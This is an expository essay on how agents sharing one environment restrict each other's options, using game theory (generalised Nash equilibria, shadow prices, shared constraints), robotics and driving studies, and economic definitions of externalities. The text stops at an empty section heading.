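# Externalities Among Agents That Share One Environment, and Whether the Coupling Can Be Avoided

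## What does it mean for agents to share an environment?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in one environment, such as robots on a warehouse floor, programs on a server or drivers on a road. One agent's actions can change what the others can do, what their actions lead to, what they gain and what they find out. This dependence is the *coupling* between the agents. A robot that stops in a narrow corridor holds up every robot behind it. A program that uses up an account's quota leaves nothing for another program on that account, even if a different person wrote it for an unrelated purpose. Neither case requires the agents to be hostile or to have any information about each other.

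### States, joint actions and transitions

An agent is anything that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions: a person, a robot, a piece of software. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, for instance the position of every robot on the floor. At each step every agent picks an action, and the list of all these picks is the *joint action*. A *transition function* then takes the present state and the joint action to the next state or, where chance plays a part, to a probability for each possible next state. For $n$ agents, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a teaching text, writes it as

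$$P: S \times A^1 \times \dots \times A^n \rightarrow \Omega(S)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A^j$ is the set of actions of agent $j$, and $\Omega(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. Add a reward function for each agent and the result is a stochastic game, the standard model of several agents that act over time.

This formula has $n$ sets of actions but only one $P$. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, draw the same picture for two agents. Each has its own sensors, internal states and policy (the rule by which it picks actions), but a single mechanism changes the common world in response to both agents at once. Each agent's sensors, internal states and actions are therefore part of the other's outer world. *Multiagent Framework*, a textbook treatment, likewise counts both nature and the other agents as an agent's environment, but warns that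 an agent that plans strategically should not treat other strategic agents as mere nature, since it might negotiate with them.

An agent's *feasible set* is the set of choices open to it, given what the others have chosen. Its *reachable states* are the states it can bring about from the current state within a stated number of steps. Because these depend on what the other agents do during those steps, a count of reachable states means little unless we specify what the others do.

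### A corridor with three cells

A corridor has three cells in a row, and Robot B stands in the left one. At each step, a robot may move one cell or stay put. No cell can hold two robots, and a robot that tries to enter an occupied cell stays where it is.

Alone, robot B can reach all three cells within two steps, counting the one it already occupies. If robot A stays in the right-hand cell, B can reach only the left and middle cells. If A stays in the middle cell, B can reach only the cell it already occupies, however much time it has. B has the same motors, battery and program in all three cases. But if A starts in the middle and moves right at the first step, B can move into the middle at the second, so it can reach two cells. The number of cells B can reach therefore depends on how A behaves throughout, not only on where A starts.

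With B in the left cell, A can reach both the middle and right cells whichever of the two it parks in. Parking in the middle rather than the right halves the number of cells B can reach without changing the number A can reach.

A need not know that B exists. Suppose A parks in the middle of the corridor because the charging socket is there, and its program contains only a map of the corridor and A's own position. A drives to the socket and charges exactly as it would in an empty corridor. Ay and Löhr define an agent's world by treating two states as the same for the agent if its sensors would behave identically under every possible sequence of its actions. By this definition B is part of A's world, because A could detect B by trying to drive left and failing. But A has no reason to drive left, so it never detects B.

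The same problem arises outside corridors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot moving a box across a room to argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else in it. If the environment includes another agent, that indifference extends to the other agent's options. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) presents a formal model in which each agent plans with all the information it needs for its own task, but without information about the joint effects of the agents' actions that don't bear on that task. Harmful side effects then appear when the agents carry out their plans at the same time. Each agent's movements and task reward depend only on its own local state and action, so every agent can do its own task well and the side effects can still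 occur.

### Four channels of coupling

One agent can affect another through four channels: state transitions, rewards, observations, and the choices open to the other agent. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) covers the first three in a model of two agents. The model has a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, a reward function $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$, and an observation function $O(o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2, s')$, which gives the probability of what each agent observes. All three depend on both agents' actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The agents are a team with a single reward, like rovers exploring a planet together, but the model also fits agents with separate interests if each has its own $R$.

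One agent's actions can change the options available to another. A diner who books the last table leaves the next caller with one fewer option, and while one program holds a lock on a file, no other program can write to it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give an example of a resource, such as a bridge or a communication line, that at most two agents can use at once. Agents 1 and 3 each need it for two units of time, and agent 2 needs it for three. If agents 1 and 2 go first, agent 3 has to wait two units, at a cost of 1 per unit. The capacity of two is a shared constraint, a limit that the agents' choices must jointly satisfy.

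An agent may also keep all its choices and find that the same action now leads somewhere else. Two people push a swing door from opposite sides and neither gets through. Two programs read a counter that stands at 5, each adds one, and each writes back 6, so that one of the two additions vanishes. Goldman and Zilberstein's example is a pair of rovers on opposite sides of one obstacle, each of which tries to shove it out of the way; where either rover ends up depends on whether the other is shoving too. They say that agents have *independent transitions* when this cannot happen, which for agent 1 means

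$$\Pr(s_1' \mid (s_1, s_2), a_1, a_2, s_2') = \Pr(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)$$

and correspondingly for agent 2. In words: for someone who has agent 1's own situation $s_1$ and its action $a_1$, no fact about agent 2 improves the prediction of where agent 1 goes next.

One agent can also change what another agent's outcome is worth. *Multiagent Framework* describes two neighboring shops whose owners both want the street to be clean and inviting. They may compete for customers, and they may not care how the other arranges the store. If one owner lets rubbish pile up on the pavement, the other can still dress the window as planned, but it will bring in less business. Similarly, two search programs may both work as designed but fetch the same document for the same user, which makes the second copy worthless.

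The last channel is knowledge, because one agent's action can change what another observes. Someone who switches off the light in a shared room changes what everyone else in it can see. A program that fills a common log with routine messages can hide a warning that a monitoring program needs. In Goldman and Zilberstein's rover example, one rover can turn a flashlight on or off, and the other may then observe something different from the same spot. They define observations as independent when what an agent observes depends only on its own movement and its own action.

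The line between the first two channels depends partly on how one writes the model. Goldman and Zilberstein give each agent a fixed set of actions, so a robot can still try to enter an occupied cell, but the move fails. Zlotkin and Rosenschein attach preconditions to actions, and an agent cannot take an action whose preconditions do not hold. The blocked corridor fits either description, and B is stuck under both. A single physical fact can also involve more than one channel. Goldman and Zilberstein mention sites that can hold only one robot at a time. Such a site limits where the second robot can go, and it also lets the first robot infer from its own position that the other is somewhere else, without seeing it or receiving a message.

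### Domains with and without side effects

The designer of a model decides whether its agents can get in each other's way, often by leaving out a limit. Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, computer scientists who studied how programs with different owners might negotiate, made that decision explicit by sorting the settings in which agents meet into classes. The two classes that matter here are *task-oriented* and *state-oriented* domains.

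Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, define a task-oriented domain by a set of tasks, a list of agents and a cost function $c$. For any finite set of tasks $X$, $c(X)$ is one agent's cost of completing them all. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and the cost of an empty set is zero. Because $c$ does not depend on the other agents' tasks, each agent can always finish its own tasks at that cost. Their standard example is a pair of postmen who start at the post office, visit the addresses on their letters and return. Each postman can carry any number of letters, and his cost is the distance he walks. The two may benefit from swapping letters before they set out. If they cannot agree on a swap, each delivers his own letters and is no worse off than if the other did not exist.

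In a state-oriented domain, an agent's goal is instead a set of acceptable final states of the world. The agents' plans move the whole world from one state to another, and their actions have side effects. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example is a couple with one car and two workplaces. Each spouse, if alone in the world, would do best to take the car, but whoever takes it deprives the other of it. They can still both get to work if the husband drops his wife off and drives on, but he then makes a longer trip than he would have made alone.

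Side effects can also help. At the weekend, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and the wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she takes the car, she also clears the garage for him. On a weekday, the same act would have left him without a lift to work, so whether it helps or harms him depends on what he wants that day. Task-oriented domains exclude both helpful and harmful side effects. For example, one postman never delivers another's letter by chance, because somebody has to hand it to him first.

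The absence of side effects in the first class depends on an assumption about resources. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assume that in task-oriented domains common resources are in general unrestricted and every agent has whatever it needs. Two versions of their delivery problem show why this matters. In the task-oriented version, agents bring containers to warehouses that can hold any number of them. In the state-oriented version, each warehouse has a limited capacity, and an agent cannot unload at a full one. Suppose a warehouse holds ten containers, and one agent brings six and another brings five. Either load would fit alone, but together they exceed the capacity by one, so whichever agent arrives second leaves with a container still on board. The state-oriented version also limits each truck to five containers, but this limit doesn't couple the agents, because it doesn't apply to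 anything they share and each can rent as many trucks as it likes.

Agents can make each other worse off even when their goals are compatible. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a puzzle with blocks in a few numbered slots on a table, in which each of two agents wants one particular block on top of another in a particular slot. Each agent could do this in two operations if it were alone. A final arrangement can satisfy both, but any joint plan to reach it takes at least eight operations, twice the total they would need separately, so at least one agent must perform more operations than it would alone.

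Zlotkin and Rosenschein also show that every task-oriented domain is a special case of a state-oriented one. Agents with no side effects on each other are therefore the exception, and a single shared limit is enough to create side effects. In another of their task-oriented examples, two programs query a common database and pay for each query. If the operator capped the number of queries the database answers in an hour, as a real operator might well do, each program could use up queries that the other needs.

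This coupling raises two questions. The first is what kind of problem it is. Economists use *externality* to mean a direct effect of one agent's action on another's welfare or possibilities that does not work through prices, but a robot parked at a charging socket, or a program that fills a warehouse schedule, may not fit everything they attach to the word. The second is whether designers can remove the coupling by keeping the agents apart or building them differently, or whether some of it remains as long as the agents act in one world.

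## How does one agent's choice shrink another's options?

When robot A parks in the middle cell of the three-cell corridor, it removes that cell from robot B's feasible set. Ordinary games in game theory don't allow for this, because each player has a fixed set of strategies and the other players' choices affect only how well each strategy turns out. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player can still choose scissors against an opponent who plays rock, although scissors loses. To describe the corridor, we need a model in which one agent's choice changes the set from which another agent chooses.

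### Games in which the options depend on the others

In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), the economist Gerard Debreu modeled social systems in which each agent has a range of actions, but the other agents' actions determine which of these it may choose. He proved that under general conditions such a system has an equilibrium, in which every agent's action is permitted and no agent has an incentive to switch to another permitted action.

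Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used this result to prove that a competitive economy can have prices at which demand does not exceed supply for any good. An ordinary game was not enough because a consumer can choose only the goods it can afford, and prices and possibly some of its income depend on what other agents do. Arrow and Debreu called their model an *abstract economy*, a game in which one agent's choice affects both the payoffs and the available actions of others. In their economy, only the consumers' options depend on what others choose. Firms choose from fixed sets of production plans, and an invented participant, who sets the prices, also chooses from a fixed set.

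The current name for this kind of model is the *generalised Nash equilibrium problem*. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s choice, $x_{-i}$ the choices of all the other agents, and $J_i$ the cost that agent $i$ wants to keep low. Agent $i$'s feasible set is written $X_i(x_{-i})$, and the agent looks there for the choice with the lowest cost. It has found one when

$$J_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \le J_i(y, x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every option } y \text{ in } X_i(x_{-i})$$

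A *generalised Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every agent has made its best feasible choice, given what the others have chosen. If each agent's feasible set does not depend on the others' choices, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the generalised version, an agent can be in equilibrium even if it would strongly prefer another option, because the others' choices have made that option infeasible.

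Such an equilibrium may not exist. Arrow and Debreu's proof requires, among other things, that each feasible set is never empty, changes continuously with the others' choices, and is *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether a power plant is on or off, violate convexity. *Equilibrium modeling and solution approaches inspired by nonconvex bilevel programming* (Harwood, Trespalacios and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for such cases that finds an equilibrium if there is one and otherwise finds the outcome closest to equilibrium by a measure defined in the paper.

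It also matters whether the agents share a constraint. A shared constraint puts the same limit in every agent's problem. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, gives the standard case of players who consume a common resource and together cannot use more than the stock. With non-shared constraints, each agent has to respect only its own limits when it changes its choice, even though those limits depend on what the others do. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves that a two-player game of this second kind may have no equilibrium, even when each constraint has a simple concave shape. Such limits could conflict if, for instance, a guard robot had to stay within one metre of a visitor and the visitor had to stay at least two metres from the robot, because no positions would satisfy both rules.

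Researchers often avoid this problem by assumption. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024) first gives individual players their own constraints, then assumes for simplicity that all players share them and are equally responsible for satisfying them. But sharing a constraint does not settle which players must change their choices to satisfy it.

### A pool of ten units

Two agents draw on a pool of 10 units, say gigabytes of memory on a server. Agent 1 would like 8 units and agent 2 would like 6. Each agent's cost is the square of the gap between what it wants and what it takes:

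$$J_1 = (x_1 - 8)^2, \qquad J_2 = (x_2 - 6)^2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 10$$

The agents are coupled only through the limit, since neither agent's cost depends on the other's draw. Without the limit, each agent would take what it wants, for a total of 14, and would have no reason to care about the other.

Given $x_2$, agent 1's best choice is to take 8 units, or whatever remains if that is less. Agent 2 likewise takes 6 units or whatever remains. In equilibrium they must use up the 10-unit pool, because they cannot both have what they want, and an agent that was still short would take any unit left over. Neither takes more than it wants, so $x_1$ is at most 8 and $x_2$ is at most 6, which means $x_1$ is at least 4.

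Every split of the 10 units with $x_1$ between 4 and 8 is therefore an equilibrium. At (7, 3), for example, agent 1 wants one more unit and agent 2 wants three more, but the pool is empty and neither wants to give anything back. The split (9, 1) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 wants only 8 units and would return one.

| Split ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Total cost | Shadow price for agent 1 | Shadow price for agent 2 |
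|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| (7, 3) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| (6, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| (4, 6) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

There are infinitely many equilibria because the agents can split units into fractions. Wei attributes such continuous families to the common constraint. In the pool, both agents' best choices lead to the same equation, $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, and one equation cannot determine two numbers. Moving from one equilibrium to another always helps one agent and hurts the other, so no equilibrium is worse for both agents than another. But the total cost at the ends of the range is twice what it is in the middle.

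### The shadow price of a unit

The *shadow price* of a limited resource is the rate at which an agent's cost would fall if it could have slightly more of it. Nobody has to pay this price. It measures how tightly the limit binds. To calculate it for agent 1, we add the limit to its cost with a multiplier $\lambda_1$ and set the derivative with respect to $x_1$ to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = (x_1 - 8)^2 + \lambda_1 (x_1 + x_2 - 10), \qquad 2(x_1 - 8) + \lambda_1 = 0$$

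This gives $\lambda_1 = 2(8 - x_1)$, and the same steps for agent 2 give $\lambda_2 = 2(6 - x_2)$. At (6, 4) both shadow prices are 4. We can check agent 1's by giving it an extra tenth of a unit. Its cost falls from 4 to $1.9^2 = 3.61$, a saving of 0.39, or roughly 4 per unit. A whole extra unit would save only 3, because the saving per unit shrinks as agent 1 gets more. At (8, 2), agent 1 has all it wants, so its shadow price is zero, while agent 2's is 8. If the pool held 20 units, both shadow prices would be zero.

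Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) gave the usual way to pick one equilibrium out of the many. It studied games in which both the payoffs and the constraints may depend on every player's strategy, and proved when such games have an equilibrium and when it is unique. Rosen's *normalised equilibrium* links the agents' shadow prices for a shared constraint. Wei uses "normalised" for any fixed proportion between the shadow prices and calls the equal case a *variational equilibrium*, while many other papers reserve "normalised" for the equal case.

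In the pool, setting $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ gives $8 - x_1 = 6 - x_2$. Since $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, the only solution is (6, 4). Each agent falls 2 units short, and the total cost is 8, the lowest of any split. Equal multipliers minimize total cost here because neither agent's cost depends on the other's draw, which need not be true in other games.

The number 4 would also work as an actual price. If agent 1 had to pay 4 per unit, it would minimise $(x_1 - 8)^2 + 4x_1$ and take 6 units. Agent 2, facing the same price, would take 4 units. Each would arrive at its share without knowing the other's choice, although whether anyone should levy such a charge is a separate question.

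### The advantage of moving first

Now suppose the agents draw in turn. If agent 1 goes first, it takes 8 units and agent 2 takes the remaining 2. If agent 2 goes first, it takes 6 and leaves 4. These outcomes, (8, 2) and (4, 6), are the two ends of the range of equilibria. The total cost is 16 in both cases, and the agent that moves second bears all of it.

The first mover gets this advantage just by taking the amount it would have taken if it were alone, as robot A did when it drove to its charging socket without knowing about robot B. The second agent's need doesn't change that amount. Agent 2 would save 8 per unit at the margin if agent 1 left it a little more, but agent 1's cost does not include that saving.

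Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, analyze a game of the same form, in which two players who want 1 and ½ share one unit. Its equilibria run from (1, 0) to (½, ½). They identify the two ends as the outcomes of *Stackelberg* games, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The equal-multiplier solution, (¾, ¼), is again halfway between them.

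The order in which agents choose can also affect how much they produce in total. In an example from Wei, two players each want to make their own number as large as possible, subject to $2x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 2$. We can think of the numbers as amounts of two products made from two materials, with 2 units of each material in stock. Each unit of player 1's product uses two units of the first material and one of the second, and player 2's product uses the reverse. If both start from zero and player 1 goes first, it makes 1 unit and uses up the first material, so player 2 can make nothing. Neither player can then improve its own position, so they stay at (1, 0), for a total of 1. At Wei's variational equilibrium, (⅔, ⅔), the total is 1⅓. A program that searches for an equilibrium by optimising for one player at a time has the same problem, and Wei warns that its answer may depend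 on where it starts and which player it optimises for first.

### Who has to yield?

The two agents at the pool together want 14 units, but only 10 are available, so they must give up 4 between them. The limit does not determine how much each gives up. Setting their shadow prices equal is one way to split the reduction, but it relies on comparing the agents' losses, which the equilibrium does not require.

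For example, tripling agent 2's cost to $3(x_2 - 6)^2$ leaves the equilibria unchanged, because agent 2 still wants 6 units and still takes whatever remains when it can't have them. But its shadow price becomes $6(6 - x_2)$, which moves the equal-multiplier solution from (6, 4) to (5, 5). Whether agent 2 deserves the extra unit depends on whether its costs really are three times as important. There may be an answer for two programs whose owners measure delay in dollars, but a delivery robot and a pedestrian on the same pavement have no obvious common scale.

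Pustilnik and Borrelli make the choice explicit by giving each player a weight on the shared constraint. In the pool, we can write the two shadow prices as $\lambda_1 = \alpha\sigma$ and $\lambda_2 = (1-\alpha)\sigma$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is a common multiplier. The solution is then

$$x_1 = 8 - 4\alpha, \qquad x_2 = 2 + 4\alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 0, agent 1 gives up almost nothing. When $\alpha = ½$, the result is again (6, 4), and when $\alpha$ is close to 1, agent 2 gets nearly all it wants. Pustilnik and Borrelli interpret the weights as the players' relative "aggressiveness", with a lower weight for a more aggressive player. Neither the limit nor what the agents want determines $\alpha$, so someone has to choose it.

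They add that equal multipliers have become so standard that many papers use them without mentioning the assumption. To show that the assumption can matter, they describe a race on a two-lane track. Car 1 has the first lane to itself. Car 2 starts at position 0.5 in the second lane, behind car 3 at 0.75, and may not pass through it. Car 3's objective is to help car 1 beat car 2 with as little effort as possible, so the sensible plan is to stay put and block the lane. In the equal-multiplier solution, however, car 3 spends effort driving forward to 1.125, which lets car 2 advance right behind it.

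This is still an equilibrium, because once car 2 is at 1.125, car 3 cannot be any further back without a collision. Every other outcome in which the two cars end at the same position between 0.75 and 1.125 is also an equilibrium. Equal multipliers result in a bad one for car 3 because they split the burden of avoiding the collision between both cars, when car 3 could have left all of it to car 2.

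### What if both choose at once?

In a generalised game, agent 1's feasible set depends on agent 2's choice, but if they choose at the same time, agent 1 does not know that choice. Agent 1 may try to take 8 units while agent 2 tries to take 6. The pair (8, 6) exceeds the limit, and the model assigns no outcome to it. In an ordinary game, every combination of strategies has an outcome, so it is debatable whether the agents are still playing a game.

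Arrow and Debreu faced a related difficulty. A consumer who owned shares in a loss-making firm might be unable to afford anything, leaving its feasible set empty. They therefore counted negative dividends as zero when defining what a consumer can afford. This makes no difference in equilibrium, since a firm can always produce nothing and so never chooses a loss. Their rule guarantees each consumer an option, but it doesn't stop two agents from choosing the same unit.

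One response is for the agents to agree on a split before they act. The agreement is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by leaving it while both stay within the limit. A common signal, like a traffic light, can replace negotiation. In *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) illustrate such signals with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be peaceful or aggressive, and both get nothing if they clash by both being aggressive. When the players randomise independently in equilibrium, each is aggressive two times in five, so they clash in 16% of rounds and earn 6 each on average. A device that draws one of three outcomes at random, and tells each player only part of the result, raises the average to 7 and prevents clashes. The paper extends this idea to games with shared limits, where a recommendation can be stable because any departure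 from it either brings the player no gain or breaks the limit.

Another reply is that each agent can restrain itself by predicting what the other will take and taking no more than what is left. This works only if the predictions are good. Suppose each agent at the pool expects the other to take everything it wants. Agent 1 then takes 4 units, agent 2 takes 2, and 4 units go to waste, at a total cost of 32. If each instead expects the other to take only what is left, together they try to take 14 units from a pool of 10.

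Finally, something outside the agents may enforce the limit. A server with 10 gigabytes cannot hand out 14, so it has to refuse or trim a request, and its rule for doing so determines which agent gets less. If it serves requests in order of arrival, it turns a simultaneous choice into a sequential one and produces (8, 2) or (4, 6). A price can also enforce the limit. In a version of the game that Wei describes, an additional player sets the price and everyone else has a fixed set of choices. But the total is guaranteed to stay within the limit only in equilibrium. At a starting price of zero, the agents at the pool would still ask for 14 units.

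The same need arises in the algorithms of *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games* (Flam and Ruszczynski, 2008). They leave much of the choice to individual players, but the players still have to coordinate repeatedly on the way to equilibrium because something must enforce the shared constraint. The objection therefore does limit what the theory can explain. A generalised equilibrium describes where agents can settle within a limit, but some further arrangement has to keep them there.

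### Options that disappear later

So far the agents have drawn on the pool only once. If they act over several steps, an agent can also remove options that nobody is trying to use yet.

Suppose the 10 units have to last for two days. Agent 1 wants 4 units a day and agent 2 wants 3, and the cost on each day is again the square of the shortfall. On the first day both take what they want, 7 units in all. The limit doesn't bind, and neither agent gets in the other's way. On the second day they want 7 units again and find 3. Even if they divide the shortage of 4 equally, the total cost is 8. Had each taken one unit less than it wanted on both days, the total would have been 4. But an agent that holds back on the first day has no guarantee that the unit it saved will still be there for it on the second. (This pool does not refill; resources that regrow raise further questions.)

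For vehicles and robots, the lost options are often positions and routes. Researchers therefore treat an agent's whole planned path as its choice. The shared constraint then applies at every moment along the path, so if one car's path puts it in the middle of a crossing three seconds from now, no other car's path can put it there at that time.

Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested this approach with an autonomous Renault Zoé and a human-driven car. On a closed test track, the two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights from opposite directions, and both turned left. The Zoé's planner searches for a pair of plans, each setting one car's path and speed. It scores the pair by how much either driver could gain by switching to another plan that respects the shared constraints. A score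 of zero means the pair is an equilibrium, and a pair that breaks the constraints gets an infinite score.

In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human driver had cleared the shared zone. In another, it crossed first while the other car was still far away. The planner took less than 50 milliseconds on average in every configuration that Naidja and colleagues timed. It checks only a random sample of alternative plans, so a score of zero means only that it found no better plan in that sample. It also computes the human's plan from assumed objectives, which the actual driver may not share. The two runs show that the method can operate on a real car, but in both, one car was out of the way before the other arrived, so they do not show what happens when a human driver refuses to yield.

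Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) study refusal to yield in a second paper, *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*. They simulate a human and a robot carrying a three-metre load together. The partners must keep the right distance from each other, and no part of the load may touch an obstacle, so each partner's position limits where the other can go. The weight $\alpha$ from the pool is here the human's share of responsibility for these constraints. At 0.5 the two are equally responsible. At 0.05 the human walks almost straight to the goal, and the robot takes a longer path to accommodate this.

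In the most demanding test, the simulated human followed a preset path with random disturbances and did not react to the robot. Pustilnik and Borrelli ran 200 simulations for each value of $\alpha$. With equal responsibility, the pair avoided the obstacles throughout in 59.5% of runs. The figure rose to 71.5% at $\alpha = 0.3$, 73% at 0.1 and 75% at 0.05. The differences among the last three could be chance, but the gap between them and equal responsibility is less likely to be. Pustilnik and Borrelli's explanation is that, with equal responsibility, the robot assumes the human will help resolve a dangerous situation and reacts too late when no help comes.

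The test was designed to reward a robot that expects no help, since the simulated human never gave any, but a quarter of the runs still failed. A low $\alpha$ suits a robot whose partner will not adapt. If both partners were robots and each relied on the other to yield, they would repeat the mistake of the two agents who reached for 14 units.

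## Is the restriction an externality in the economist's sense?

When robot A parks in the middle of the three-cell corridor, robot B loses two of its three cells and gets nothing in return. This resembles what economists call an *externality*, and they have a large body of theory about what to do with externalities. Before borrowing that theory, we need to know whether the term applies here, and economists have had trouble defining it. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that rigorous definitions were not readily available. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, still could not find a clear general definition.

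### Welfare and possibilities

According to the textbook Managerial Economics and Strategy's *Externalities*, an externality occurs when the actions of others affect a person's well-being or a firm's production capability directly rather than through prices. Banerjee's *Externalities* similarly describes an impact on the "utility or technology of another" that is independent of markets.

Both definitions cover effects on well-being and effects on production capability. Loud music that keeps a neighbor awake affects well-being. In economic theory, a firm's technology is the set of all combinations of inputs and outputs it could choose, so an action that changes a firm's production capability changes its feasible set. An action can also change a consumer's feasible set. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) quotes the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, who formalised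 externalities by letting consumption sets, as well as utility functions and production sets, depend on what other agents do. A blocked corridor therefore fits the definition even if B has no well-being.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Arrow explains the main theorem in favor of markets, which is that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient provided, among other things, that each firm's range of possible production plans does not depend on other agents' decisions. B's range of plans depends on where A parks, so the theorem does not guarantee an efficient outcome in the corridor.

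Economists disagree about whether an externality has to be unintended. Berta reports that some, including Mishan, Baumol and Oates, tried to limit the word to accidental side effects, whereas Arrow's formal treatment contains no such limit. Robot A does not know that B exists, so its effect on B is an externality under either definition. The racing car's effect counts only under Arrow's, because the car blocked the lane on purpose. The broader definition is more convenient here, since a blocked agent loses the same options whether or not the other agent meant to block it.

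### Outbid, or too late

A loss of options is not always an externality. Consumers in Arrow and Debreu's economy also limit one another's options, but the equilibrium can still be efficient because they do so through prices.

Suppose two programs need the last available hour on a server. The hour is worth \$60 to the owner of program 1 and \$90 to the owner of program 2, and it costs the operator nothing to provide. If program 1 were the only customer, its owner would pay the minimum charge of \$40 and gain \$20. Instead, program 2 wins the hour with a bid of \$70. The first owner loses the option of using the hour and the \$20 gain. But the operator receives \$30 more than it would have, and the second owner gains \$20. The three together are \$30 better off because the hour goes to the job that is worth \$30 more.

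Now suppose the operator charges nothing and serves requests in order of arrival. If program 1 arrives first, program 2 finds the hour gone. An hour that could have produced \$90 of value produces \$60, and nobody receives the missing \$30. (If program 2 happens to arrive first, nothing is wasted, but only by luck.)

Effects that work only through prices are *pecuniary* externalities. Economists usually call direct effects *technological* externalities. Berta traces the distinction to Jacob Viner in 1931 and describes how Tibor Scitovsky reaffirmed it in 1954, when he identified technological externalities with direct interaction among producers, among consumers, or between producers and consumers.

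*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) gives the standard argument for why pecuniary effects cause no inefficiency in an otherwise perfect market. When a price rises, sellers gain exactly what buyers lose. People also change what they buy and make, but if each was already doing the best they could at the old price, and that price reflected the true cost of the good, a small adjustment leaves them almost exactly as well off. The argument requires that everyone takes prices as given and that markets are complete, meaning there is a market for everything people care about, including insurance against every risk.

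### When price effects are wasteful too

Real markets are incomplete, and *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses an example to show the consequences. Two equally large groups each make a different good, and everyone wants both goods. Two states of the world, say a wet year and a dry year, are equally likely, and everyone must decide how much to prepare for each before knowing which will come. A member of the first group who prepares only for a wet year makes 2 units if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry. One who prepares only for a dry year makes 1 unit if it is dry. Members can also prepare partly for each, and the second group's output follows the same pattern with wet and dry swapped. Once the weather is known, people trade at market prices, but they cannot buy insurance beforehand.

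In equilibrium, each member of the first group makes 1.115 units in a wet year and 0.4425 in a dry one, and everyone's expected utility is 1.2091. If everyone prepared a little more for the year that suits them, so that these amounts became 1.2035 and 0.3983, everyone's expected utility would rise to 1.2106. Nobody does this alone, because one person's output has no noticeable effect on prices. But if both groups did it, the first group's good would be cheaper in wet years, when the second group is poor, and the second group's good would be cheaper in dry years, when the first group is poor. These price changes would partly make up for the missing insurance.

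Greenwald and Stiglitz proved more generally that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, some combination of taxes and subsidies would almost always make everyone better off. In their simplest case of imperfect information, firms hire workers from a pool and can't tell good workers from bad ones. Each worker who joins the pool changes its average quality, which matters to every employer, but no price reflects that change. Any small tax that raises the average is beneficial.

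Greenwald and Stiglitz regard practically all economies as incomplete or imperfectly informed, so in practice it is a weak defence that an effect works only through prices. If programs bid for computing time and their owners can't insure against price spikes, a program that drives up the price may do harm that nobody else's gain offsets. But the theorem does not establish that the harm is large. In Lee and Zeckhauser's example, everyone's expected utility could rise by about 0.1 per cent.

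### Which externalities are worth correcting?

Even a direct externality may be best left alone. Buchanan and Stubblebine call an externality *Pareto-relevant* if changing the activity could make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off.

Suppose A could charge at another socket, at an extra cost of \$5 to its owner. If the blocked corridor costs B's owner \$8, B's owner could pay \$6 to have A moved and both owners would gain, so the externality is Pareto-relevant. If the blockage costs B's owner only \$3, B's owner would not pay enough to cover the \$5. The externality is then not Pareto-relevant, even though B is just as stuck, because moving A would cost more than it saves. In the 10-unit pool, the split (8, 2) is Pareto-relevant if the agents can pay each other, because agent 2 would gain much more from another unit than agent 1 would lose.

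The blockage may also do B's owner no harm, because B has no errand in the other two cells. B still has fewer possibilities, so the blockage meets the textbook definition, but there is nothing to correct. A designer should be careful with this conclusion, since B may have an errand there tomorrow.

Berta notes that, by Buchanan and Stubblebine's own account, economists generally use "externality" only for the Pareto-relevant kind. On that usage, whether A's parking is an externality depends on what the cells are worth to each side, as well as on how many B loses.

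### Who restricts whom?

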